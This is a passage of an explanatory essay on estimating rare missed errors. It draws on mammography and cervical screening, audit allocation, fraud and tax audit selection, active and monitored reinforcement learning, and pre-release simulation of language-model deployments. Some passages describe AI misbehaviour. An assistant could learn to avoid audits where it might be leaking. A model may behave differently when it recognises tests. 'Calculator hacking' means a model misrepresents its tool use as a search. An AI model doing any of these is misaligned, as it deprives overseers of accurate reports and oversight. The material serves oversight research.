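Kunar and colleagues tried to lower people's threshold for reporting a tumour by giving them false feedback. They added tumours to 20 of 500 mammograms and asked people without medical training to find them. Whatever their actual results, one group of 20 read that most people miss 20 percent of cancers and that they were missing about 40 percent. This group then missed fewer cancers than a control group but raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell mammograms with tumours from those without did not change significantly. When people read criticism of both kinds of error, false alarms still rose, but misses no longer fell reliably.

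Appeals to motivation had mixed results. Signing a pledge to search carefully improved people's ability to tell targets from non-targets in a letter search but had no detectable effect with mammograms. Stressing the medical importance of the task reduced missed cancers without a detectable rise in false alarms, although the statistical analysis attributed the reduction to a lower threshold for reporting cancer.

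Giving people unequal rewards for different targets is the human version of cost-sensitive learning. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023), people looked for three targets that appeared at different rates. Larger rewards for the rarer targets led to faster responses and fewer misses than equal rewards, but rarity still had a stronger influence than reward. Speed and misses alone do not show whether people got better at distinguishing targets from non-targets or became more willing to answer "present". Earlier studies had mixed results on whether rewards help.

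Chen and Howe asked whether planted cases would be a better use of staff time than a second reader. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. The alternative had one reader per image and used the time saved for "catch trials", extra images that always contained a target and came with feedback. These raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 percent.

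The participants, mostly students, found more targets with catch trials. When the targets were letters, weak evidence suggested that discrimination also improved. When they were blurred discs resembling tumours, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20 percent, and discrimination was no better than with double reading. Some of the extra false alarms may have come from the review stage, where a flagged image in the catch-trial condition had two chances of being confirmed. Chen and Howe advise against a clinical trial of the method.

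### What carries over to a trained model

Most of these remedies try to shift a person's decision threshold, which nobody can set directly. If a trained model estimates the probability of harm, developers can set its threshold without planted cases, based on how bad each of the two errors is. A long run of harmless cases will not change that threshold unless they retrain the model. An RL policy that only shares or refuses a file has no separate threshold, so developers would have to change its rewards or add a model that estimates the risk.

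An AI assistant that chooses how many emails to read before sharing a file could learn to stop too early if its reward penalises delay, because almost every extra check finds nothing. An ordinary image classifier doesn't have this problem, because it performs the same calculation on every image.

Probes help mainly with targets that resemble them. This has a closer parallel in training, where generated leaks also help mainly with similar leaks. The mechanisms differ, though, because probes direct a person's attention while training changes parameters that many cases share.

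The low-prevalence effect matters for AI when people supply the labels. Suppose reviewers, like the radiologists, catch 88 percent of leaks in a test where half of the cases are leaks, but only 70 percent in ordinary work. If they check all of the assistant's million requests and find 70 of the 100 leaks, developers who assume the 88 percent rate from the test will estimate that there were about 80.

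Changing the reviewers' behaviour would take a large number of planted leaks. Raising the share of leaks to 1 percent would take about 10,000, and raising it to 44 percent would take about 786,000. Measuring how many leaks the reviewers miss in ordinary work takes far fewer, as with the seeded slides used in cervical screening. Evans and colleagues used only 50 cancers, but with 15 missed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate is wide, from about 19 to 44 percent.

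## Which cases should a limited number of audits check?

Planted leaks test how well reviewers recognise invented leaks. To find real ones, the developers have to audit ordinary requests, checking each one carefully whether or not anything looked wrong. Suppose they can audit 10,000 of the million requests and, unlike in real audits, recognise every leak in the requests they check.

If auditors check a random 1 percent of requests and there are 100 leaks in total, they find one leak on average. The chance of finding none is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. Each leak they find counts as 100 in the estimated total, so the estimate can only be 0, 100, 200 and so on.

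A risk score makes it much easier to find leaks. Suppose a model ranks requests by apparent risk, and 80 of the 100 leaks are among the 10,000 highest-ranked requests. Auditing only those requests finds all 80 but provides no information about the other 990,000. The audit results would be the same whether the unaudited requests contained 20 leaks, as they do here, or 2,000.

The developers could instead audit 5,000 requests from each group. They would find about 40 leaks in the top group, each counting as 2 in the estimate. In the rest they would find only 0.1 on average, each counting as 198. They would have a 90 percent chance of finding none there, which would put the estimated total at about 80. A single find there would raise it to about 278. The estimate averages the correct total of 100 but is seldom close to it.

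### The most accurate way to divide the audits

Let group h contain N requests, of which the developers audit n, and let S be the standard deviation of the outcome within the group. For a yes-or-no outcome as rare as a leak, S is close to the square root of the leak rate. If each leak found counts N/n times, the variance of the estimated total is approximately

Σ over groups of N² × S² / n

One more audit in a group reduces its term by about N² × S² / n². As long as this reduction is larger in one group than in another, moving an audit to that group makes the total more accurate. At the best division the reductions are equal, which requires

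n proportional to N × S

This is the square-root rule from importance sampling again. A request in the top group is about 400 times as risky as one outside it, so it should be about 20 times as likely to be audited. N × S is about 890 for the top group and 4,450 for the rest, which gives the top group a sixth of the budget.

| Audits in the top group | Audits in the rest | Leaks found | Typical error in the estimated total |
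|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (natural share) | 9,900 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,670 (most accurate) | 8,330 | 14 | 52 |
| 5,000 (equal split) | 5,000 | 40 | 63 |
| 8,000 (in proportion to risk) | 2,000 | 64 | 100 |
| 10,000 (risk only) | 0 | 80 | unknown |

The most accurate division puts five-sixths of the audits where the developers expect to find almost no leaks, and it finds 26 fewer leaks than an equal split. Dividing the audits in proportion to risk may be better if the developers can still limit the damage from each leak they find. This method finds 64 times as many leaks as random audits and estimates the total about as well.

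Even the best of these estimates is typically off by half of the true total. To reduce the error to 10 leaks, the developers would have to audit the whole top group and 165,000 of the other requests. If they chose requests purely at random, they would need about 500,000 audits.

The rule also requires the leak rates, which the audits are supposed to reveal, but rough guesses are usually enough. If the developers thought that the rest contained 5 leaks instead of 20, their division of the audits would raise the typical error only from 52 to 54. But if they thought it contained none, S would be zero, and the rule would leave that group with no audits to correct the mistake. So they need a minimum number of audits in every group, whatever the risk score predicts.

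### Learning only from the likeliest cases

The risk score's early mistakes may become permanent if the developers retrain it on audited requests and audit only high-scoring ones.

Insurers run this risk because they usually investigate only the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud. Revelas, Boldea and Werker compared this practice with a randomised alternative in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025). In their model, the probability of fraud depends on a weighted sum of a claim's features, and the insurer updates its beliefs about the weights after each investigation.

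In one simulation, claims had two features, each between 0 and 1, and the true weights were both 1. The insurer initially believed the weights were around 2 and 1. It always investigated the claim it thought most likely to be fraudulent, which had both features at 1 every time. The outcomes of these investigations depend only on the sum of the weights, so weights of 2 and 0 fit them as well as 1 and 1 do. Learning the correct sum moves the insurer's initial estimates towards 1.5 and 0.5, and more of these investigations cannot move them closer to the truth. The model would then give the correct probability of fraud for every claim the insurer investigates, but for a claim with the first feature at 1 and the second at 0, it would give 82 percent when the true figure is 73 percent.

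Alternatively, the insurer can draw claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. It then mostly investigates suspicious claims but occasionally checks one that looks innocent. Over 50 simulated runs of 1,000 investigations each, this strategy's estimates settled around the true weights.

Revelas and colleagues prove only part of what their simulations suggest. They prove that an insurer can update its model with the usual formulas, as if it had picked the claims at random, provided that its choices depend only on what it has already observed. They also prove that a strategy learns the true weights if an endless record of its investigations would be enough to determine them. They conjecture that a strategy will produce such a record if the claims it investigates keep varying in every direction. (Formally, the average of each claim's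 feature vector multiplied by its own transpose must approach a fixed, invertible matrix.) They have only simulation evidence that the randomised strategy works, and they leave the proof to future work.

They also tested Thompson sampling, a standard method for bandit problems. It divided the claims into 50 groups, drew a plausible fraud rate for each group based on the results so far, and investigated a claim from the group with the highest draw. Its estimates of the high fraud rates soon became accurate, but its estimates of the low ones remained poor because it seldom investigated groups that seemed safe. The test gave the randomised strategy an advantage. That strategy's model had exactly the mathematical form that generated the data, so each investigation improved its estimates for all the claims, while Thompson sampling treated the groups as unrelated. Thompson sampling is also a method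 for finding frauds, whereas the test measured how well each strategy estimated the rates.

The first simulation provides little evidence about rare harm, since every possible claim in it had at least a 50 percent chance of being fraudulent. In the assistant's case, sampling in proportion to risk would put only about 2,000 audits outside the top group, and those audits would have a 96 percent chance of finding no leak.

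These strategies also need the recorded features to capture everything that links the choice of claims to fraud. If claims adjusters act on something else, such as a nervous voice on the phone, a model trained on the claims they audit overestimates the risk of the unaudited ones. *Selection bias and auditing policies for insurance claims* (Pinquet, Guillén and Ayuso, 2007) corrects for this without random audits. It estimates two equations together, one for whether an adjuster audits a claim and one for whether the claim is fraudulent, and allows their unexplained parts to be correlated. The correlation measures how strongly the adjusters' unrecorded reasons are related to fraud.

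The results were close to those from random auditing, but they were somewhat unstable when the researchers changed the variables in the equations. The method replaces random audits with an assumption about the statistical form of the adjusters' hidden information. Without some random audits, an insurer would find it hard to tell whether that assumption had failed.

Choosing audits by predicted risk can also be unfair. If investigators check one group more often, they find more fraud in it, and a model trained on those findings will select the same group again. *Look and You Will Find It*, by Weerts, Theunissen and Willemsen, cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used citizenship as a risk factor and wrongly accused many applicants who were not Dutch. In the paper's simulations with artificial card payments, between a tenth and a half of the daily checks were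 set aside for exploration. Using these checks on the payments the model was least sure about reduced the harm from biased data more than checking payments at random did.

They describe the results as preliminary, and they raised the fraud rate to 10 percent to make the effects easier to see. Checking uncertain cases may also work less well for errors that look harmless. If a risk model's training data included no skilled impostors, it could rate an impostor's request as safe with high confidence, and this method would not select the request for an audit.

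### Tax audits with two purposes

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long divided its audits between the two aims. Its operational audits target returns that are likely to understate the tax owed. A separate research programme audits a random sample, stratified by income and other characteristics, to estimate the "tax gap" between what people owe and what they pay. The random audits also supply training data for the models that select the targeted ones. Random audits burden honest taxpayers, but the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, TIGTA (2025), reports that the existing selection models also produce a high percentage of audits that lead to no change in the return.

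Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, worked with the IRS to see whether one set of audits could serve both purposes. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works as follows:

1. A model predicts how much additional tax an audit of each return would reveal.
2. A formula converts the predictions into scores, and a setting, α, determines how strongly the scores favour high predictions.
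3. The method sorts the returns into bins with similar scores.
4. For each audit, it draws a bin with probability proportional to the bin's average score, then picks a return from that bin at random.
5. It weights each result by the inverse of the return's chance of selection, which keeps the estimate for the whole population unbiased.

A low α makes the selection nearly random, while a high α favors the returns expected to bring in the most revenue. The method can also guarantee every bin a minimum chance of selection, for the same reason that the assistant's developers need some audits in every group.

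The researchers tested it on research audits from 2006 to 2014, where they knew every return's outcome. Each year, an algorithm chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and received the results a year later. The table shows the revenue over the whole period and the errors in the estimated average underpayment. Bias is the average error across 20 versions of the data, and spread is the standard deviation across those versions.

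| Method | Revenue | Bias | Spread | Audits with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Same audits, estimate from the random ones only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, highest revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
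| Adaptive Bin Sampling, less spread | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

All the methods except random selection raised about the same revenue, given the uncertainty. Adaptive Bin Sampling therefore removed nearly all of the bias while giving up little or no revenue. But its estimates were not the most accurate. Counting both bias and spread, its typical error was at least 25 percent, compared with about 15 percent for random audits and 10 percent for the model's estimate when some of the audits were random. Henderson and colleagues still consider the model's estimate unacceptable for many public purposes. Nothing guarantees that its bias will stay small, and government guidelines have called for statistically valid estimates.

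Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions worked better here than in the insurance simulation. Henderson and colleagues suggest that tax returns vary so much, and the model's errors are so large, that even this strategy covers a wide range of returns. They caution that this may not be enough in a larger population. Giving extra priority to returns with uncertain predictions meant auditing more people with high incomes, probably because predictions for them are generally less precise, but it didn't raise more revenue. Another difficulty with this strategy is that uncertainty can come from noise that more audits won't remove.

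Underpaid tax is also common. Random audits found a change of at least $200 in 47 percent of the returns, so a sample of 600 contained hundreds of useful cases. By contrast, a random sample of 600 of the assistant's requests would have a 94 percent chance of containing no leaks.

Henderson and colleagues wrote that the IRS was already incorporating the results of this and related research. The IRS has since adopted a mixed design, although it is unclear how much of it comes from their study. *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, describes the new process, first used for tax year 2019. The IRS uses models to score each return, then draws two samples. The first has 1,500 returns, drawn at random from subgroups based on how much a return might reveal about new kinds of underpayment, and every return has some chance of selection. The second has 2,500 returns likely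 to lead to large changes in tax.

The IRS stopped using its traditional sample after 2019. Its research programme used to audit more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for lower-paid workers, and now audits fewer than 500. Officials told GAO that smaller samples would make the overall estimate less certain. The IRS hopes to make up for this by combining the research audits with operational ones, but it would then have to correct again for targeted selection.

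It is not yet clear whether the new design works better. In October 2024, the IRS wrote a plan to evaluate it, but by May 2025 the agency had paused work on a process for validating the models, according to GAO's later updates. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the research group also lost 63 employees who had worked on AI at least part-time.

### When the learner has to pay to see its reward

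In these examples, people decide which cases to check, whereas active RL leaves that decision to the learner. At each step, the agent chooses an action and whether to observe the reward at a query cost, c. The reward counts towards the agent's total whether or not the agent sees it. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial in which the treatments are cheap but a doctor's assessment of each additional patient costs £5,000, so at some point another assessment is no longer worth the money.

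*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) places the bandit version of this problem within the theory of partial monitoring, which classifies problems by regret. Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with always making the best choice and never incurring a query cost. Over n rounds, worst-case regret is zero in "trivial" problems, grows like √n in "easy" ones and n^(2/3) in "hard" ones, and is proportional to n in "hopeless" ones, where the learner may never improve. Ordinary bandits are easy, but adding a query cost makes them hard.

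A rough calculation shows where the two exponents come from. To tell apart two options whose average rewards differ by Δ, a learner needs about 1/Δ² observations. In an ordinary bandit, each trial of the worse option loses only Δ, so the comparison costs about 1/Δ. With a query cost, it costs about c/Δ², so close comparisons become very expensive. A learner that skips the comparison may lose Δ in every round, or Δ × n in total. The worst case is the gap at which comparing and not comparing cost the same:

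- free observation: 1/Δ = Δ × n, so the loss is about √n
- query cost c: c/Δ² = Δ × n, so the loss is about c^(1/3) × n^(2/3)

Over a million rounds with c = 1, these are about 1,000 and 10,000.

The best strategy in such a bandit is to query for a while and then stop for good. If querying is not worthwhile now, it will not be worthwhile later, because the learner will have no new information and fewer rounds left in which to use an answer.

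### Why an optimistic agent never looks

Standard exploration methods can fail completely at active RL. Suppose the assistant can have a person review a request after it has shared the file, but loses 5 points for each review. It meets 10,000 requests of an unfamiliar kind, of which 1 in 100 leads to a leak. An optimistic agent assumes that sharing always earns 1 point, so it expects 1 point without a review and −4 with one, and never asks for a review. Sharing a file is worth about −9 points on average, while refusing would lose only about 1 point. Reviewing 300 requests would use 1,500 points and have a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one leak. If the assistant then refused the remaining requests, it would lose about 78,000 fewer points on them than if it kept sharing.

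Schulze and Evans point out that an optimistic agent plans as if its assumptions about the rewards were facts, so it has no reason to query them. Thompson sampling fails in the same way, because it draws one plausible set of rewards and plans as if that set were true. Methods that learn the value of each action from experience learn not to query, because an action with a query always earns less than the same action without one, by the amount c deducted for each query.

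Schulze and Evans have the agent plan over its future beliefs. Before it acts, the agent simulates what it might learn from a query and how that would change its later choices. An existing planning algorithm of this kind queried far too little because the simulated agent did not learn from the rewards it saw within a simulation, so queries looked useless. Schulze and Evans corrected this, and their version was close to optimal on small problems, but they also report obstacles to using it on larger ones.

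Planning of this kind also identifies rewards that are not worth observing. If every route through a task includes the same step, the reward for that step cannot affect which route is best. Likewise, an audit of the assistant can improve its decisions only if some possible result would change what it does.

### Rewards that only a monitor can reveal

The agent may have to do more than accept a penalty to see its reward. In a monitored Markov decision process, such as the earlier corridor with a button, a separate process called the monitor determines when the agent can see rewards. The agent may have to switch on a sensor or find a human expert who is free.

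The exploration method from Parisi and colleagues uses counts of how often the agent has tried each action in each situation, rather than reward estimates, to decide what to explore. If the least-tried combination has been tried too few times for the time elapsed, the agent goes to that situation and tries that action. Otherwise, it takes the action that seems best. To find its way, it trains a set of navigation policies that are rewarded only for reaching their target. The agent always sees this reward, so hidden rewards cannot mislead the exploration. The required number of visits grows only with the logarithm of time, so exploration takes up a shrinking share of the agent's steps.

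This approach provably converges to the best policy if the agent can reach every situation and can see every reward under some condition. In tests on small grid worlds with five kinds of monitor, it was the only method that found the best policy in the vast majority of runs in every setting. The other methods did well when all rewards were visible, but many of their runs failed even when a monitor hid half of the non-zero rewards at random. However, the method tries every action repeatedly, including the worst ones. An assistant that explored this way would have to be kept in a sandbox, because its exploration would include leaking files.

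*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* deals with rewards that no amount of exploration can reveal. Its algorithm alternates between two kinds of episode. In "observe" episodes, the agent seeks out rewards that it has never seen. After n failed attempts to see a reward, it treats the chance of seeing it on the next attempt as at most

1 − exp(−β/n)

where β sets the level of confidence. With β = 3, the limit is 26 percent after 10 failures and 0.3 percent after 1,000, so the agent gradually loses interest. In "optimise" episodes, it acts on what it knows and assumes that any reward it has never seen is the worst possible.

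The paper gives the first bound on learning time in such problems. It limits the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than the best cautious policy, and it is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. If rewards are visible 5 percent of the time, the bound is 20 times as large as with full visibility. The algorithm did better than the method from Parisi and colleagues in 43 of 48 test problems and about as well in the other five. In one task where rewards were visible only 5 percent of the time, even with the monitor on, telling the agent in advance how the monitor worked reduced the steps it needed by 30 percent.

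Assuming the worst about kinds of requests that nobody ever audits is safe, but it can lose many points. If half of the assistant's requests were of these kinds, the cautious policy would refuse all 500,000 of them and lose about a million points.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) classifies problems by whether an agent could learn the best policy from everything it could ever observe. A problem is solvable if one policy is best under every reward function that fits those observations, and unsolvable if no policy is. In the extreme case, which the paper calls hopeless, every policy is best under at least one of these functions. An agent that never sees any reward faces a hopeless problem, since nothing it could observe would favour one policy over another. The assistant's problem would be unsolvable if nobody could ever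 check some kind of request and the right response depended on what a check would show.

These definitions treat each situation separately, but a neural network can apply what it learns in one situation to another. Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained a simulated robot to water plants, using a network that predicted the rewards it couldn't see. The robot performed almost optimally in some formally unsolvable problems. In others, the network wrongly treated unmonitored situations like monitored ones, and the robot behaved badly. To make the robot more cautious, they trained several reward models and chose a policy that did well according to the most pessimistic of them. This helps only if the models' predictions differ in the unfamiliar situation. If they had all been trained on audits of ordinary colleagues, they might all classify a convincing impostor as safe.

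They also compared ways of handling a missing reward during training. In one experiment, the robot earned 1 point for watering a dry plant and could give up 0.2 points to see the reward for an action. With the predictive network, it learned to water the plants and then stopped checking the rewards. When the researchers counted every unseen reward as zero, the robot kept checking at every step, because watering a plant appeared to earn 0.8 points if it checked and nothing if it didn't.

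Ordinary feedback rewards the assistant for leaks that nobody notices, so if it could choose which of its actions to have audited, training would teach it to avoid audits wherever it might be leaking. The developers should therefore choose which actions to audit and treat the outcomes of unaudited requests as unknown.

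## How can the true rate of missed errors be measured?

Even when random audits find no leaks, developers can use them to put an upper bound on the leak rate. If the true rate is r, the chance that n randomly chosen requests contain no leak is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about exp(−r × n). This chance drops to 5 percent when r × n is about 3. After n clean audits, the developers can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

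By this rule, 5,000 clean audits are still consistent with a leak rate as high as 6 in 10,000 requests. At the assistant's actual rate of 1 in 10,000, 5,000 audits would have a 61 percent chance of finding no leaks. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean audits. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives the same calculation for language models. In 100,000 sampled responses, a behaviour needs a true rate of about 0.003 percent to have a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once.

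The 3/n limit holds only if the auditors recognise every leak they check. If they recognise a share s of them, the limit rises to 3/(n × s). With s = 0.3, the limit after 5,000 clean audits is 20 leaks in 10,000, and with s = 0 there is no limit, however many audits are clean.

### When the second check misses more than the first

Cervical screening laboratories have used imperfect audits for decades. Technicians examine cells from the cervix under a microscope for abnormalities, and other staff rescreen some of the slides reported as negative to estimate how many abnormal slides the technicians missed. Most US laboratories that use this method report a sensitivity well above 95 percent, according to Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*. Large blinded studies have consistently found a sensitivity of about 80 percent.

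The gap arises because rescreening is a poor test. Renshaw, Lezon and Wilbur (2001), in *The human false‐negative rate of rescreening Pap tests*, analysed 25,124 slides from a clinical trial. When even the mildest category counted as abnormal, rescreening missed 73 percent of the abnormal slides it should have caught, more than three times the miss rate of the first screening. At the next grade up, it missed all of them, though there were few of these. The 2009 paper gives the shares caught as 30 percent and zero, respectively.

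Suppose a laboratory has 100 abnormal slides and its technicians catch 80. If rescreening catches 30 percent of the other 20, it finds 6, and the laboratory calculates its sensitivity as 80/86, or 93 percent. If rescreening catches none, the figure is 100 percent. A worse audit therefore makes the original screening look more accurate. Rescreening probably misses so many because the remaining abnormal slides have already been overlooked once and are very rare among the negatives.

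Published miss rates can also differ because they measure different things. CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)*, a review from the 1990s, found figures from under 1 percent to 93 percent. In one study, reviewers found abnormalities in 2 percent of 19,474 slides that had been read as negative. Those misses made up 30 percent of the abnormal slides, which is the false negative rate. Some other studies rechecked only slides from women at high risk or with a later diagnosis, where misses are much more common.

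### A quick look at everything, and seeded slides

With limited staff time, a laboratory can rescreen a few slides slowly or all of them quickly. Even a perfect reader who fully rescreened a random 10 percent of the negatives would find only about 2 of the 20 missed slides. A quick look at all the negatives would find 6 if it caught 30 percent of the missed slides. Castanon (2020) reports in *Technological advances* that a 60-second look at every negative slide became the recommended method in the UK because it prevented false negatives as well as a normal-speed check of 10 percent.

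Neither method reveals how many abnormal slides the reviewers themselves miss. At least two laboratories in Wales tested this by seeding the negatives with slides they knew to be positive. If reviewers find 15 of 50 seeded slides, they catch about 30 percent, and the 6 real misses they found stand for 20:

missed errors = errors found on review / share of seeded errors found = 6 / 0.3 = 20

This works only if the seeded slides are as hard to recognise as the ones the technicians missed. If they are easier and the reviewers find 30 of the 50, the estimate falls to 10.

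Planted leaks can correct the rule of three in the same way. If the assistant's auditors recognise 60 of 100 planted leaks, the upper limit on the leak rate after 5,000 clean audits rises from 6 to about 10 in 10,000. Some of the planted leaks would have to be as convincing as a skilled impostor's request, which is difficult to arrange if nobody has ever caught such an impostor.

### What two checkers' overlap reveals

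Two people who independently check the same cases can estimate how many errors both of them missed, without planting any. Say that one auditor finds 60 leaks, a second finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The first auditor found 30 of the second's 50 leaks, or 60 percent. If that is also the share of all leaks that the first auditor finds, the total is 60/0.6 = 100. In general,

estimated total = first auditor's finds × second auditor's finds / finds in common

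Together the auditors found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different leaks, so about 20 escaped them both.

Renshaw and colleagues describe how a laboratory at McGill University in Montreal used this principle on 51,792 slides. Before the full screening, a different technician looked at each slide for about 45 to 90 seconds and recorded a verdict, which the full screener did not see. Pathologists decided the cases that either of them had flagged. Because the quick look came first, it covered both the abnormal slides that the full screening would find and those it would miss. The researchers could therefore measure how often the quick look itself failed and correct for it.

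For example, suppose the full screening finds 80 abnormal slides, the quick look finds 48, and 40 slides are found by both. The laboratory then knows of 88 abnormal slides, and the full screening seems to have caught 80/88, or 91 percent. Its corrected sensitivity is the share of the quick look's 48 slides that the full screening also caught, which is 40/48, or 83 percent. The McGill laboratory's corrected sensitivity was 85 percent in one eight-month period and 88 percent in the next, with individual technicians ranging from 64 to 100 percent.

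The calculation is valid only if the errors one checker misses are no harder than average for the other to catch. Shared blind spots break this requirement. Suppose 60 of the assistant's 100 leaks are careless mistakes and 40 involve skilled impostors, and each auditor independently catches 90 percent of the careless mistakes and 10 percent of the leaks involving impostors.

| | Careless mistakes | Impostors | Total |
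|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Found by each auditor | 54 | 4 | 58 |
| Found by both | 48.6 | 0.4 | 49 |

The estimated total is 58 × 58 / 49, or about 69 leaks. The auditors found 67 different leaks between them, so they would conclude that they had missed about 2, when they had actually missed 33. The estimate is too low because both auditors find the same easy cases, which inflates the overlap. A second auditor with different training or different evidence, such as server logs, would help more than one like the first. However, if the two specialise in different kinds of leak, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high.

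### Waiting for missed cancers to appear

Many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms, so screening programmes count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening found nothing and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports the results of MASAI, a Swedish trial whose main outcome was the frequency of interval cancers.

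The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Under the trial's protocol, the AI-supported method was "non-inferior" if the results ruled out an increase of more than 20 percent, and the upper limit of 1.18 just meets that condition. But the confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not prove that AI reduced interval cancers.

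Even a trial of this size leaves so much uncertainty because the outcome is rare. The rates correspond to only about 82 and 93 interval cancers. The standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is therefore roughly √(1/82 + 1/93), or 0.15, which is enough to explain the width of the reported confidence interval.

Sensitivity, which in this trial is the share of cancers found at screening out of all those found at screening or in the interval, rose by more than chance would easily explain. Based on the percentages, screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the increase therefore came from additional cancers found at screening. Some of these might have caused no symptoms for years, and similar cancers in the group screened without AI would then not have been counted as missed.

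*Indicators to identify cancer screening providers with suboptimal case detection* (Lei, Falcaro and colleagues, 2025) explains why an interval cancer is an imperfect sign of a miss. Some interval cancers began after the screening, so they could not have been detected then. Some missed cancers grow too slowly to cause symptoms before the next screening, so they are not counted as interval cancers. Routine records often don't show whether a cancer is new or was missed, and a programme has to wait years for the data before it can correct a poor provider.

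Randomisation should make new cancers equally common in both groups, so they do not create a difference between the groups, but they do move the ratio closer to 1. If 0.5 per 1,000 women in each group had a new cancer, the rates of cancers actually missed would be 1.05 and 1.26 per 1,000, a ratio of 0.83.

### Rechecking the slides that preceded cancers

Investigators can also re-examine the original test to see whether the abnormality was visible. Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski (2023), in *Reasons for truly negative cytology reports*, did this for the Polish cervical screening programme. They linked about three million slides from 2010 to 2013 with the national cancer registry and found 613 negative results followed by invasive cancer within 42 months. They analysed the slides for 374 of those results.

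A reviewer who knows that a patient developed cancer may see signs of it in a normal slide. The researchers therefore mixed in 866 randomly chosen slides from the same laboratories. Three pathologists, each with over 30 years of experience, judged all the slides independently. They knew the subject of the study but not which slides came from patients who later developed cancer. At least two of them had to agree on each verdict.

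| Verdict | Slides before a cancer | Random slides first reported as normal |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 54.6% | 23.9% |
| Normal | 24.3% | 55.9% |
| Unsatisfactory | 12.6% | 13.9% |
| No agreement | 8.6% | 6.4% |

The researchers conclude that misreading was the main cause of the false negatives. The extent of misreading is less certain, because the experts also called almost a quarter of the randomly selected "normal" slides abnormal. The programme had originally reported only 2.6 percent of its slides as abnormal. If another 24 percent really were abnormal, its sensitivity would have been about 10 percent, far below the 80 percent found in blinded studies elsewhere. The experts therefore probably called too many slides abnormal, perhaps because they knew the purpose of the audit. They also agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance would predict, especially on the random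 slides.

Without the random slides, an investigator would have blamed the original screeners for all of the 54.6 percent. The assistant's developers would be tempted to make the same mistake if they reread only the emails behind known leaks. Every odd phrase would look like a warning that the assistant should have noticed, until they also read some harmless emails for comparison.

### Rerunning old conversations with a new model

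Developers of language models would rather not wait for harm to appear after release. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for estimating error rates in advance. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, call it deployment simulation:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, with identifying details removed.
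2. Keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Have another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grade the responses for known kinds of misbehaviour, and search them for new kinds.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Across 60 comparisons, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Because the rates ranged from under 1 to over 300 per 100,000 responses, the correlation can be high even when individual forecasts are several times too high or too low.

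The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. The previous model's rate of 11 would have been a closer prediction. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation was no more accurate on the study's main measure than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had the smaller error in 8 of 11 cases.

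Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that a perfect copy of the environment would have reduced the worst error to a factor of about 2.5. An accurate simulation matters for an assistant that can send files, because rerunning its requests on live systems could cause real leaks. For coding agents, the researchers had another language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When it had access to the original conversation, the code and records of earlier tool use, its imitation was so realistic that a model trying to pick out the real run chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time.

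Real conversations also avoid the problem that a model may behave differently when it recognises an artificial test. A detector classified 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations and 5.4 percent of the real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9 percent of each group of traditional evaluations.

The researchers also calculated how common a new kind of misbehaviour could be without their audit detecting it. With about 700,000 conversations, the limit was 0.00286 percent, or about 29 in a million. The rule of three would give about 4 in a million. The higher figure allows for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour and assumes that the audit may miss anything that occurs fewer than ten times but never misses anything more frequent. The only evidence that it never misses more frequent misbehaviour is that it would have discovered calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release.

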